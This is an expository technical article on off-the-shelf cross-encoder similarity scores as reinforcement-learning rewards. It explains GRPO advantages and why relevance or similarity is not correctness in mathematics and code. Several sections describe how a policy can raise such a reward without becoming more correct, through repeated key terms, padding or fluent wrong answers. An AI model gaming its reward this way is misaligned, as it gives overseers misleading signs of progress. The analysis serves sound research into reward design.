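# Similarity scores from general-purpose cross-encoders as training rewards, and why they can fail in mathematics and code

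## Background: rewards from reference answers, and what a cross-encoder is

A cross-encoder is a language model, usually a small one, that takes two texts as a single input and returns one number for how well they match. Search engines use cross-encoders to rank results. Researchers have also begun to use such scores to train larger language models. The larger model writes an answer, the cross-encoder compares it with a reference (a known good answer, a worked solution or a list of steps), and the score becomes the reward that the larger model is trained to increase. A cross-encoder is "off-the-shelf" when researchers use it as published, without further training for the task.

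How well this works seems to depend on the task. In *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an off-the-shelf cross-encoder to reward steps in failed attempts that resembled steps in a successful one. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 93.7% success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The paper that introduced the underlying training method, without the extra reward, had reported 86.7%. In preliminary experiments on mathematics and code, Xu, Chen and colleagues saw no clear improvement. They attributed this to the cross-encoder, which could not reliably tell a correct derivation step from a subtly incorrect one.

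### How a language model learns from a reward

The policy is the model being trained. Training repeats four steps. First, the policy writes several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same prompt. Second, a reward function gives each rollout a number. Third, the training program compares the numbers. Fourth, it adjusts the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring rollouts more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. The adjusted policy then writes the next batch. According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of many such runs, writing rollouts takes up most of the time because it is the only step that proceeds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

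For the comparison, many systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Verma traces to DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how well the policy ought to do on a given prompt. GRPO replaces that network with the average of the group. If rollout i has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

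A positive advantage makes every token in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and they cap how far a single update can move a token's probability, typically at about 20%. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) used groups of eight rollouts. If two of the eight are right and earn 1, and the other six are wrong and earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58.

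Now suppose a graded scorer gives the two right rollouts 0.92 and the six wrong ones 0.90. The advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. The policy can learn only from differences within a group, so a scorer that overrates all eight rollouts by the same amount does no harm. But dividing by the standard deviation also gives a gap of 0.02 the same effect as a larger one, whatever caused it. If the scorer rated longer sentences 0.02 higher, sentence length would drive the update as strongly as correctness did in the first case. One variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards.

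### Exact match and its two drawbacks

When a question has one short answer, the simplest reward is exact match. In Fetanat's version for mathematics, a program extracts the final answer from the response, converts it to a standard form, and compares it character by character with the reference. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

This needs answers in a standard form. Gupta and Joshi point out that a checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Often the checker fails earlier, when it tries to find the answer in the output. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. On open-form mathematics, their extraction rules failed on more than 60% of the outputs of Llama-3 70B and around 20% of those of Qwen-3 32B. These models were only being evaluated, and a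 policy trained with a reward that depends on the format would probably learn it. But learning a format doesn't help with explanations or summaries, which have no standard form.

The other drawback is that hard questions may give no training signal. If every rollout in a group fails, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves the general case, that when all rewards are equal, each reward minus the mean is zero. Groups in which every rollout succeeds also give no signal, but the policy can already do those tasks, whereas in an all-failed group it has produced no success to learn from.

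How often this happens is easy to work out. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of size G contains both right and wrong answers, when each rollout succeeds with probability p:

s = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts and p = 0.5, the chance of a mixed group is over 99%. With p = 0.01 it is just under 8%, so more than nine groups in ten contribute nothing. Verma describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability in which the reward was exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. In another of Verma's runs, on competition mathematics, the model learned steadily from the mixed groups even though 70% of steps showed zero reward.

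### Why a graded comparison looks attractive

A soft score, which can take any value between 0 and 1, eases both problems. A near miss can score higher than a wild guess, so scores can vary even within a group of wrong responses. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea to hard problems without a neural scorer. It breaks an expert's solution into steps and rewards each of the policy's steps for its similarity to the expert's. The reward is 2M/T, where M is the number of elements in the matching blocks of the two sequences and T is the total number of elements in both. The method excludes from training any prompts whose rollouts all score about the same. Verma recommends graded rewards but warns that they offer more ways to raise the score without getting more answers right.

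The case is stronger for free-form answers, because exact match is not an option there. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain answers to the Italian medical-school entrance exam. Part of the reward measured how similar the model's explanation was to a tutor's, and the rest covered the final answer and the format. They tried three ways of measuring the explanation and had other language models compare the resulting explanations in pairs. Similarity from a small encoder led to an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess) of 1554, compared with 1507 for ROUGE, a metric that counts shared word sequences, and 1481 for a language-model judge. In a further comparison, answer accuracy was practically identical under all three, at 0.58, so the advantage of the similarity reward was in how much the judges liked the explanations.

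Cross-encoders also take less compute than language-model judges. A judge can assess free-form answers too, and often does it better, but GRPO needs a score for every rollout. Fetanat's settings of 32 prompts per batch, eight rollouts per prompt and 4,000 steps require about a million scores per run, and the stronger of the two judges in that study had 72 billion parameters. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, cite this computational load as a reason for building a scorer with only 150 million parameters. An encoder of that size processes a pair of texts in one pass, without generating any text.

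Measured time and memory requirements are low. Xu and colleagues report that their cross-encoder added 29.3 seconds, or 10.4%, to each training step and raised peak memory from 33.5 to 35.2 gigabytes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues timed an encoder with 210 million parameters at roughly 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop processor, and it was about as accurate as generative judges up to 70 times larger. They had first trained it on about a million labelled answers, so its accuracy does not show that an off-the-shelf encoder would judge answers well.

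### How a cross-encoder works, and two alternatives

A cross-encoder starts by joining the two texts into one sequence, with a marker at the front and a separator in between. Inside the network every token has a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token in its context. Each layer recomputes these vectors by attention: a token's new vector is a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the sequence, and the weights depend on the tokens themselves. Since both texts sit in the same sequence, a word in the response can influence the vector of a word in the reference, and the other way round, from the first layer to the last. At the end only one vector matters, the one at the front marker. In the notation of Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, slightly simplified, the score of texts a and b is

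s(a, b) = w · h + c

where h is that vector and training sets the weights w and the constant c. The score can be any real number. Many systems then pass it through a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of 4 becomes 0.98. The order survives but the distances do not. The result looks like a probability, though of what depends on the data behind the model.

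PrefBERT has this design. It takes the reference and response together, then produces the reward through a linear layer and a sigmoid. Li and colleagues trained it on 19,000 examples with quality ratings, so it is not an off-the-shelf model. Some newer rerankers are generative models. In *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted one to answer yes or no to whether a Thai text matched its Chinese source. The reward was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which is equivalent to applying a sigmoid to the difference between the two words' raw scores. Their scorer compared the Thai text with the source rather than with a reference answer.

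A bi-encoder keeps the two texts apart. It turns each one into a single vector, u and v, and a separate calculation compares them, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Pappone and colleagues used a scorer of this type. The model encodes each text separately, so the comparison can't use any detail that the vectors leave out, but the vectors can be reused. To compare each of 20 reference steps with each of 30 steps in a rollout, a bi-encoder needs 50 encodings and a little arithmetic, while a cross-encoder needs 600 joint passes. With one response and one reference, reuse saves almost no computation because the response is new every time.

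BERTScore lies between the two. It also encodes the texts separately, but it keeps a vector for every token. It finds the most similar reference token for each token of the response and averages these similarities to get the precision. Doing the same for each token of the reference gives the recall, and the usual final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses BERTScore as one of four rewards for film dialogue, where many different lines could be acceptable.

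BERTScore has done badly as the main reward in at least one direct trial. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The untrained policy averaged 3.59. Training with PrefBERT raised the average to 3.98, while training with BERTScore lowered it to 3.49. A policy half that size fell from 3.21 to 2.47 with BERTScore. The cross-encoder design may not explain the whole gap between the two rewards, because PrefBERT had also been trained on ratings and BERTScore had not.

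### What a reranker was built to do

The cross-encoders one can download ready-made are mostly rerankers, and their job is to put search results in order. In the set-up that Roitman describes, a fast keyword search fetches perhaps 100 documents, the reranker scores each of them together with the query, and the ten best go to the top. One common way to train such a model uses a query q, a relevant document d⁺ and an irrelevant one d⁻, with the loss

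L = max(0, m − s(q, d⁺) + s(q, d⁻))

The loss reaches zero once the relevant document scores at least m higher than the other document, where m is the margin. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, so this kind of training determines how documents are ranked without giving a score of 0.8 a fixed meaning.

In theory, a reranker suits GRPO rather well. With the reference as the query and the rollouts as the documents, it ranks the rollouts within the group, which is what the advantage formula needs. However, it ranks them by relevance, and a wrong answer can be highly relevant.

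### Over-crediting and under-crediting

Over-crediting means giving a response more reward than its correctness warrants, and under-crediting means giving it less. Suppose the question is when a pharmacy closes, and the reference answer is "The pharmacy closes at six in the evening." A scorer that relies on wording will over-credit "The pharmacy closes at nine in the evening", which is wrong but differs from the reference by only one word. It will under-credit "You can collect your prescription until 18:00", which is right but shares almost no words with the reference. For checkers that only accept or reject, Gupta and Joshi call an accepted wrong response a false positive and a rejected correct response a false negative. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their cross-encoder can err in both directions.

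## Relevance, similarity, equivalence and correctness

"How well two texts match" can mean at least four things, including relevance, similarity, equivalence and correctness. A scorer can measure one of these accurately and still give full marks to a wrong answer, such as the one that says the pharmacy closes at nine.

### Four relations

Relevance is a relation between a search query and a passage. At TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, human assessors grade it from 0 to 3. *UMBRELA* (2024) describes the scale, in which a passage graded 0 has nothing to do with the query, one graded 1 "seems related to the query but does not answer it", one graded 2 has an unclear or buried answer, and one graded 3 is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. The scale has no separate grade for a passage that answers the query wrongly.

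The usual test of similarity between two sentences is the STS Benchmark (for "semantic textual similarity"), a set of 8,628 rated sentence pairs that Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) compiled from six years of competitions and described in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*. Raters score a pair 5 if the sentences mean the same, 4 if only unimportant details differ, 3 if important information differs or is missing, 2 if the sentences share only some details, 1 if they share only a topic, and 0 if they share nothing.

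*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) defines when a candidate answer to a question is equivalent to a reference answer. The candidate must include all the relevant information in the reference, without adding anything misleading or too much superfluous detail. Both conditions depend on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question is which types of teachers are retiring the most, but not if it is about schools. The relation is also asymmetric, since a fuller answer can replace a terse one, but replacing the fuller answer with the terse one may lose information.

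A response is correct if it does what the question requires and what it states is true, whether or not there is another answer to compare it with. The reference answer is only evidence about whether the response is correct, and it is good evidence only if it is right and the question has a single answer.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a city on the Danube" and the reference is "Vienna lies on the Danube." The grades below are estimates from the published scales, not outputs of a model.

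| Response | Relevance to the prompt (0–3) | Similarity to the reference (0–5) | Equivalent to the reference | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Austrian capital lies on the Danube. | 3 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Budapest lies on the Danube. | 3 | 2 or 3 | no | yes |
| Prague lies on the Danube. | 3, unless the assessor checks | 2 or 3 | no | no |
| Vienna does not lie on the Danube. | 1 | about 3 | no | no |
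| The Danube is Europe's second-longest river. | 1 | 1 | no | no (true, but no answer) |

Budapest and Prague each change one word of the reference, so similarity gives a policy almost no reason to prefer one to the other, although only Budapest is right. The flat denial scores at least as high as either. Cer and colleagues' raters likewise gave an average of 3.0 to a pair of captions that described a girl in the water, one with goggles and a swimming cap and the other without them. Requiring equivalence to the reference rules out both false answers, but also Budapest. So even a perfect equivalence scorer would under-credit correct responses that differ from the reference when a question has several right answers, and it would reward responses that repeat a mistake in the reference.

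### What each type of cross-encoder learned

The best-known rerankers learned relevance from MS MARCO, a collection of real queries to the search engine Bing. *MS MARCO* (2016) describes how human editors read the ten passages that Bing returned, wrote an answer and marked the passage they had used. An editor who found the answer in one passage did not need to mark others that also contained it, so the labels are a rather rough record even of relevance. *MS MARCO Cross-Encoders*, a page from the popular open-source library Sentence Transformers, reports over 500,000 training examples and offers the models for finding passages relevant to a search query.

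The same library has cross-encoders for other relations. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* lists some trained to score similarity on the STS Benchmark and others trained to detect duplicate questions on Quora. It also lists models for QNLI, a dataset whose name refers to "natural language inference" but which tests whether a passage answers a question, a relation closer to relevance.

Proper inference models learn entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A man is carrying a canoe" entails "A man is carrying something", but not the other way round. Datasets such as SNLI label each pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment models are therefore the only ones in this group trained with a separate label for contradictions. They still compare a response with the other text, not with the facts, and would label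 Budapest neutral.

Only similarity and duplication are symmetric among these relations. Relevance, entailment and equivalence in Bulian and colleagues' sense have a direction, so the reward's designer has to decide which input should be the reference. Swapping the two texts can change the score even in a similarity model, because the architecture doesn't guarantee symmetry.

A score of 0.8 from any of these models is not an 80% chance that the response is correct. The similarity models show most clearly what it is instead. According to Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Textual Similarity*, their training minimises binary cross-entropy against the human ratings, which have to be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a pair with rating y and model output p, the loss is

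L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Its derivative with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), which is zero only when p = y. The best output is therefore the average rating that people would give such a pair. A score of 0.8 roughly means 4 out of 5, or "mostly equivalent, some unimportant details differ". A model that had learned its task perfectly would give the two captions about the girl a score of 0.6.

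Rerankers have no such scale, and their scores can be almost useless as a guide to correctness. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had an MS MARCO cross-encoder pick passages for a language model to answer from. Accuracy was 46.1% on ordinary questions and 40.9% when they reworded the questions to include a false belief or a distraction. Keeping only the reworded questions with the highest cross-encoder scores hardly improved accuracy. They also trained a second cross-encoder to predict whether a passage would lead to the right answer despite such wording. Answering only the half of the questions with the highest scores from this model raised accuracy from 52.6% to 78.0%. The two cross-encoders had much the same design, which suggests that the training target made most of the difference.

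### Two tests against human judgement

*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) tests how well similarity can stand in for equivalence. Its metric, SAS, is an off-the-shelf cross-encoder with 355 million parameters, trained on the STS Benchmark. It compares a predicted answer with a reference answer without using the question. In an example from the paper, the question is how many plant species there are in the Amazon region. The reference is "40,000" and the prediction is "tens of thousands". SAS gives the pair 0.55, and the human score is 0.50.

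They tested it on pairs of answers that people had labelled dissimilar, approximately similar or equivalent. The English pairs came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset (942 pairs), and NQ-open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google (3,658 pairs). The 425 German pairs came from GermanQuAD. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each metric and the human labels, separately for pairs of answers that share no words and pairs that share some.

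| Scorer | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, some | GermanQuAD, none | GermanQuAD, some | NQ-open, none | NQ-open, some |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS (cross-encoder) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| BERTScore, no similarity training | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

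SAS comes first in every column, and on SQuAD its correlation is in the same range as that between two human annotators (0.61 and 0.68). In SQuAD and GermanQuAD, however, both answers in a pair were references written by different annotators for the same question, so nearly all of them were correct and the labels record only how similar they were. Only NQ-open contains answers from models, labelled for whether each was correct. There the correlation falls to 0.31 for the 85% of pairs in which the answer shares no words with the reference, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. NQ-open is the dataset that most resembles a training reward, but it also differs from the others in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause of the drop.

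Bulian and colleagues trained a scorer directly on human judgments of answer equivalence. They showed raters a question, its source text, a reference answer and a candidate, and asked whether the candidate was completely different from the reference and, if not, whether it would convey at least the same information. They collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples, none of which were exact matches. Two ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time. The scorer, BERT matching (BEM), is a small BERT model trained to predict the raters' verdicts. It is a cross-encoder that takes the candidate, reference and question as input.

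On held-out examples, BEM agreed with the raters 89.7% of the time, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their verdicts. Word overlap with a tuned cut-off reached 82.9% and 0.69, and BERTScore reached 70.3% and 0.52. Rejecting every candidate would have been right 54.7% of the time. These correlations aren't comparable with those for SAS, which were calculated on different pairs with a different formula.

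Accuracy on one system's predictions was 89.3% with only the two answers as input and 90.7% with the question added. Adding the source text as well lowered it to 89.5%, perhaps because so few examples depended on it. The question therefore adds little more than a percentage point on answers this short. The direction of the comparison matters more, since accuracy on the held-out examples fell from 89.7% to 84.6% when Bulian and colleagues made BEM symmetric.

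### Inside a search cross-encoder

For a reranker there is also evidence of how it arrives at its score. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, took apart a 12-layer MS MARCO model called MiniLM. BM25 is the classic formula for keyword search. In its usual form, the score of a document d for a query q is a sum over the words t of the query:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b · |d| / avg))

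Here f is the number of times t occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length, and avg is the average document length. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words. The constant k makes each repetition count for less than the last, and b sets the penalty for long documents.

Lu and colleagues fed the model pairs of documents that differed in one respect, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" with and without an extra "Quebec" at the end. They copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the score. Thirteen attention heads (the units that pass information between tokens) matched query words with the same or similar words in the document. Their output also reflected repetition and document length, as in BM25. The model stored word rarity mostly in one direction of its embedding matrix, the table of starting vectors for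 its vocabulary. When they edited a word's value there to make it "rarer", documents containing that word generally scored higher. Four heads near the top of the network seemed to add up the matches, weighting each by the word's rarity.

To check this reading, they fitted a linear formula to these ingredients and compared it with the model's scores on 12 search datasets. The median correlation was 0.84 for the scores and 0.76 for the order of the results. Ordinary BM25 reached 0.46 on both.

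If that is most of what the model computes, it has two consequences for a reward. First, the matching is soft, so related words count as well as identical ones. In the experiments, an extra "Toronto" worked through the same four heads as an extra "Quebec". With a reference about Quebec in the query slot, a response about Toronto would therefore presumably get partial credit even though it names the wrong place. Second, a weighted total of matched words ignores word order, so it is the same for "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and for a sentence in which the dog carries the man. In Cer and colleagues' data, people gave such a pair 1.8 out of 5, while four of five leading systems gave it 4.6 or more. Those systems date from 2017 and none is a modern cross-encoder, but several relied on the same kind of word matching. A "not" in the response would also add little to the total, since it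 matches nothing in the reference, though whether real cross-encoders miss negation needs to be tested directly.

A sum of matches also does not amount to an inference. In *Inferential Question Answering*, Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues (2026) built passages from hints that point to an answer without naming it. They gave rerankers all the supporting passages for each question and had a language model answer from the top five. With the 3-billion-parameter reranker MonoT5, the language model answered 50.4% of the questions correctly, although at least one of the passages would have been enough for 90.2% of them. The 90.2% is a generous upper limit, because each question had up to 325 passages and any one of them could count.

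The circuit study doesn't show that the model ignores word order. A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 29% of the variation unexplained. Lu and colleagues suggest this could be because they did not analyse the network's other main type of layer, because their formula is linear, or because the model uses knowledge from its earlier training. A model that was quite sensitive to order could also fit the formula well on the test data, because ordinary search results differ mostly in topic and hardly ever only in word order. The result covers only one small reranker, and a similarity or entailment model may work differently.

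### The argument against these rewards

Put together, this gives an argument against using such scores to train a policy:

1. A cross-encoder's score estimates the relation that its training labels recorded.
2. For off-the-shelf cross-encoders that relation is relevance, similarity or a near relative, and not correctness.
3. Training on a reward raises the reward. It raises correctness only as far as the two go together.

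So a policy can improve steadily by the score and get no more answers right.

A cross-encoder's score estimates the relation it was trained on. This follows from the loss function, and Liu and colleagues' two cross-encoders support it. However, the estimate is only good for texts like those in the training data, so a similarity model trained on captions, headlines and forum posts may not even measure similarity well on a page of algebra. The Danube table shows that the trained relation is not the same as correctness. The two are correlated, though, so how much harm the difference does depends on the step from reward to correctness.

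That step can be made exact in a simplified case. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of a response with advantage A by e^(ηA), where η is a small step size, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let c be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. To a first approximation, the probability of a correct response then changes by

η · Cov(A, c)

where the covariance is taken over the policy's responses to that one prompt. If correct responses tend to score above wrong ones, training helps, even with a flawed scorer. If the scores don't separate them, it does nothing for correctness, and if fluent wrong answers score higher, it does harm. The correlations for SAS and BEM don't settle which case applies, because they pool answers to many different questions. A scorer could do well on such a test by telling easy questions from hard ones and still be unable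 to rank eight attempts at the same problem.

A similarity score is highest for the reference itself, which is normally correct, so a policy that fully maximized the score would normally be correct too. But most rollouts score lower, in the range where Budapest and Prague tie. With a reranker, the reference may not even score highest. According to Lu and colleagues, more occurrences of a query word raise the score, so a response that repeats the reference's key terms might outscore the reference.

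### Short factual answers

One reply is that the four relations nearly coincide when answers are short and factual. If the question is who wrote a novel, a response that means the same as the reference is correct and one that doesn't is wrong. The figures for BEM support this. It came within a few points of the agreement between human raters, and it needed the question only occasionally. It also carried over fairly well to NQ-Open, where Bulian and colleagues' own judgement agreed with BEM's on 87% of 300 predictions.

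But BEM was trained on thousands of equivalence ratings collected for that purpose, so it is not off-the-shelf in the relevant sense. SAS had no such training, which makes it the fairer test, and it did poorly on NQ-open. Even short answers can share most of their words and still differ completely in meaning. In an example from Bulian and colleagues, the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the candidate is "P is not equal to NP". The candidate gets a word-overlap score of 0.84, although it makes a different claim about computational complexity.

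A scorer that is right on average may not be good enough either, because a policy in training generates its own answers and can drift towards the kind that the scorer gets wrong. BEM learned from answers copied from a source text. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues found that it generally accepted answers from generative models that added a more specific detail, such as a middle name or an exact date, even though the source did not support the detail and the model could have invented it. The reply seems sound for grading a finished model on short factual questions, but it is weaker for training. It also does not extend to worked solutions or lists of steps, since Bulian and colleagues limit their method to short answers.

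### Rerankers that take instructions

Newer rerankers accept instructions in plain language, so perhaps one could ask for equivalence without retraining, using an instruction such as "Score this response highly only if it gives the same answer as the reference." The method Su and colleagues used for Thai, which has a yes-or-no prompt, is already a step in this direction.

Results from late 2026 suggest that an added instruction would have little effect on most rerankers. Ahmed and Al Musaddiq (2026), in *Every Clause Counts*, used InfoSearch, a benchmark that attaches conditions to search queries, such as "written for non-experts" or "official sources only". Its main measure, WISE, is positive when adding the condition moves the ranking in the right direction and negative when the ranking moves in the wrong direction. GPT-4o, ordering whole lists of documents, has a published average of 33.5.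 The best open reranker has 14.5, and two others are below zero. According to Ahmed and Al Musaddiq, most rerankers learned to judge topical relevance and treat an instruction as a few extra words. Scores are higher for conditions on keywords, which are perhaps the closest to a demand for exact content, with GPT-4o reaching 63.0 and the best open reranker 53.9.

Training with instructions helps, but unevenly. In *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026) trained rerankers on about 89,000 examples with instructions, some of them from mathematics and code. On held-out queries from the same sources, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.742 on a standard measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. On 11 unfamiliar tasks it scored 0.688, below the 0.712 of a 1-billion-parameter reranker that had not been through this training. It beat the smaller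 model on seven of the 11 tasks, but two bad failures lowered its average. A second training stage, in which a small model learned from the large model's scores for the small model's own rankings, reached 0.767. The ability can therefore carry over to new tasks, but not reliably, and an instruction to judge mathematical equivalence would differ greatly from most of the training data.

Ahmed and Al Musaddiq's best-performing system splits an instruction into a topic and separate conditions, asks a 9-billion-parameter judge model one narrow question about each, and multiplies the resulting probabilities, so a document that fails any condition scores near zero. On a sample of 300 queries, this reached a WISE of 47.6, compared with 32.9 when the same judge answered a single combined question. The combined question did better on a stricter measure, apparently because that measure compares raw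 scores, which multiplying probabilities can only lower.

One could use the same approach to compare answers, asking whether the number and unit are the same and whether the response denies anything in the reference. Price would hardly be an obstacle, since the single-question version took 85,170 calls and cost $1.22, or about $14 per million judgements on texts of that length. But the conditions in these experiments concern a document's audience, format, language, length, source and keywords, and neither study measured whether a reranker can distinguish two answers that differ in one decisive symbol.

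## How similarity scores are turned into rewards

To turn a similarity score into a reward, a designer has to decide which pieces of text to compare and how to scale the score. Most published designs compare texts with a bi-encoder or a word-overlap metric, but a cross-encoder could replace these in nearly all of them.

### Scoring the whole answer

The simplest designs, such as PrefBERT, make one comparison per rollout. Li and colleagues converted PrefBERT's training ratings from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so an output of 0.75 corresponds to a rating of 4.

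*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) reports a cruder version for medical questions. The reward is the number of distinct words shared by the model's reasoning and the reference reasoning, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, with a penalty for repetition. This gave the policy some signal, but less than rewards based on paths through a graph of medical facts. Counting shared words encourages a policy to mention the right diseases and mechanisms, but doesn't check how it connects them.

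With sentence vectors there is a different difficulty. Two explanations from the same field tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they say. Pappone and colleagues therefore subtract a second similarity:

R = 4 · [cos(g, r) − cos(g, a)]

Here g is the vector of the policy's explanation, r is the vector of the tutor's explanation, and a is the average vector of a sample of explanations. An explanation with a similarity of 0.85 to the tutor's and 0.70 to the average earns 0.60. An explanation with similarities of 0.85 and 0.80 earns only 0.20, because most of its similarity to the tutor's comes from sounding like exam explanations in general. The subtracted term differs between rollouts, so it can change how they rank.

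### Why designers want credit for single steps

A single reward per response is imprecise for long reasoning, because GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage. If the reward depends only on the final answer, and a group contains both right and wrong answers, training penalises the correct steps in failed responses and reinforces the wrong steps in successful ones. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from an 8-billion-parameter model and judged each step separately. Of the 3,252 steps in responses with a wrong final answer, 1,622 (49.9%) were correct, and of the 1,928 steps in responses with a right final answer, 350 (18.2%) were wrong. These shares come from one model and one set of problems, so they could be quite different elsewhere.

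Comparing steps with a reference can soften this, because a failed response that contains most of the reference steps can earn a higher total and so a smaller penalty. But the total still applies to every token, including the tokens in the step that went wrong. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025), which compares a model's reasoning with a teacher's, has this limitation and describes its reward as a proxy for step-level supervision. Most of the alignment methods described below have the same limitation.

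The alternative is to give each step its own reward and apply it only to that step's tokens. Xu and colleagues reward individual steps in failed attempts at household tasks. Xie and colleagues have a language-model judge link each item on a checklist to a particular step. They compare steps with the same step number across rollouts and add the result to the advantage of the tokens in each step. On six mathematics benchmarks, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 3.57 points over an earlier method that merges the checklist into one score. This supports giving steps separate credit, although the rewards came from a judge with a problem-specific checklist and not from a similarity score.

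### Aligning two lists of steps

A program compares steps by splitting both texts, for instance into sentences, and scoring every generated step against every reference step. It then has to decide which pairs count.

Suppose the question is whether Anna can collect her prescription at 18:30 today. The reference has three steps: "Today is Saturday" (R1), "The pharmacy closes at six on Saturdays" (R2) and "So Anna cannot collect it at 18:30" (R3). The policy generates "On Saturdays the pharmacy shuts at 18:00" (G1), "It is Saturday today" (G2) and "Anna should bring her insurance card" (G3). The scores below are invented.

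| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| G2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| G3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

One-to-one matching allows each step at most one partner and selects the set of pairs with the highest total score. The Hungarian algorithm finds this set without trying every combination, though this example has only six. The best set pairs G1 with R2, G2 with R1 and G3 with R3, for a total of 2.1. G3 and R3 are unrelated and are paired only because no other partners remain. A minimum score of 0.5 removes that pair and leaves two matches.

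Precision is the share of generated steps that have a match, recall is the share of reference steps that have one, and F1 is again their harmonic mean:

precision = 2/3, recall = 2/3, F1 = 2 · (2/3) · (2/3) / (2/3 + 2/3) = 2/3

Precision, recall and F1 are equal here because both lists have the same length. If the policy left out the remark about the insurance card, precision would rise to 2/2 and F1 to 0.80. If it added another irrelevant remark, precision would fall to 2/4 and F1 to 0.57. Recall would stay at 2/3 in both cases, so a reward based on recall alone would not penalise padding. A reward based on precision alone would favour a response with only one safe step. The process-mining reward is also a harmonic mean, of one measure that falls when steps are missing and another that falls when there are unnecessary steps.

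A reward can also keep the graded scores instead of counting matches. *H-GRPO* (Peh, Roy et al., 2026) does this for questions about where objects are in an image. Each step has a small question, its answer and sometimes a box around the relevant part of the image. The score for a pair of steps averages the similarity of the questions, the similarity of the answers and, if the reference has a box, the overlap of the boxes. After Hungarian matching, *H-GRPO* divides the total score of the matched pairs by the length of the longer list, which would give 2.1 / 3 = 0.70 in the example. This equals the smaller of graded precision and graded recall.

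The one-to-one rule also limits the reward a policy can get by repeating itself. If G3 were a copy of G1 and each generated step could be matched to its most similar reference step without restriction, all three generated steps would score 0.9. With one-to-one matching, the copy is matched to R3 and scores 0.4. *StructReward* (2026) applies the rule to the result of each step and also requires the matches to keep the order of the reference.

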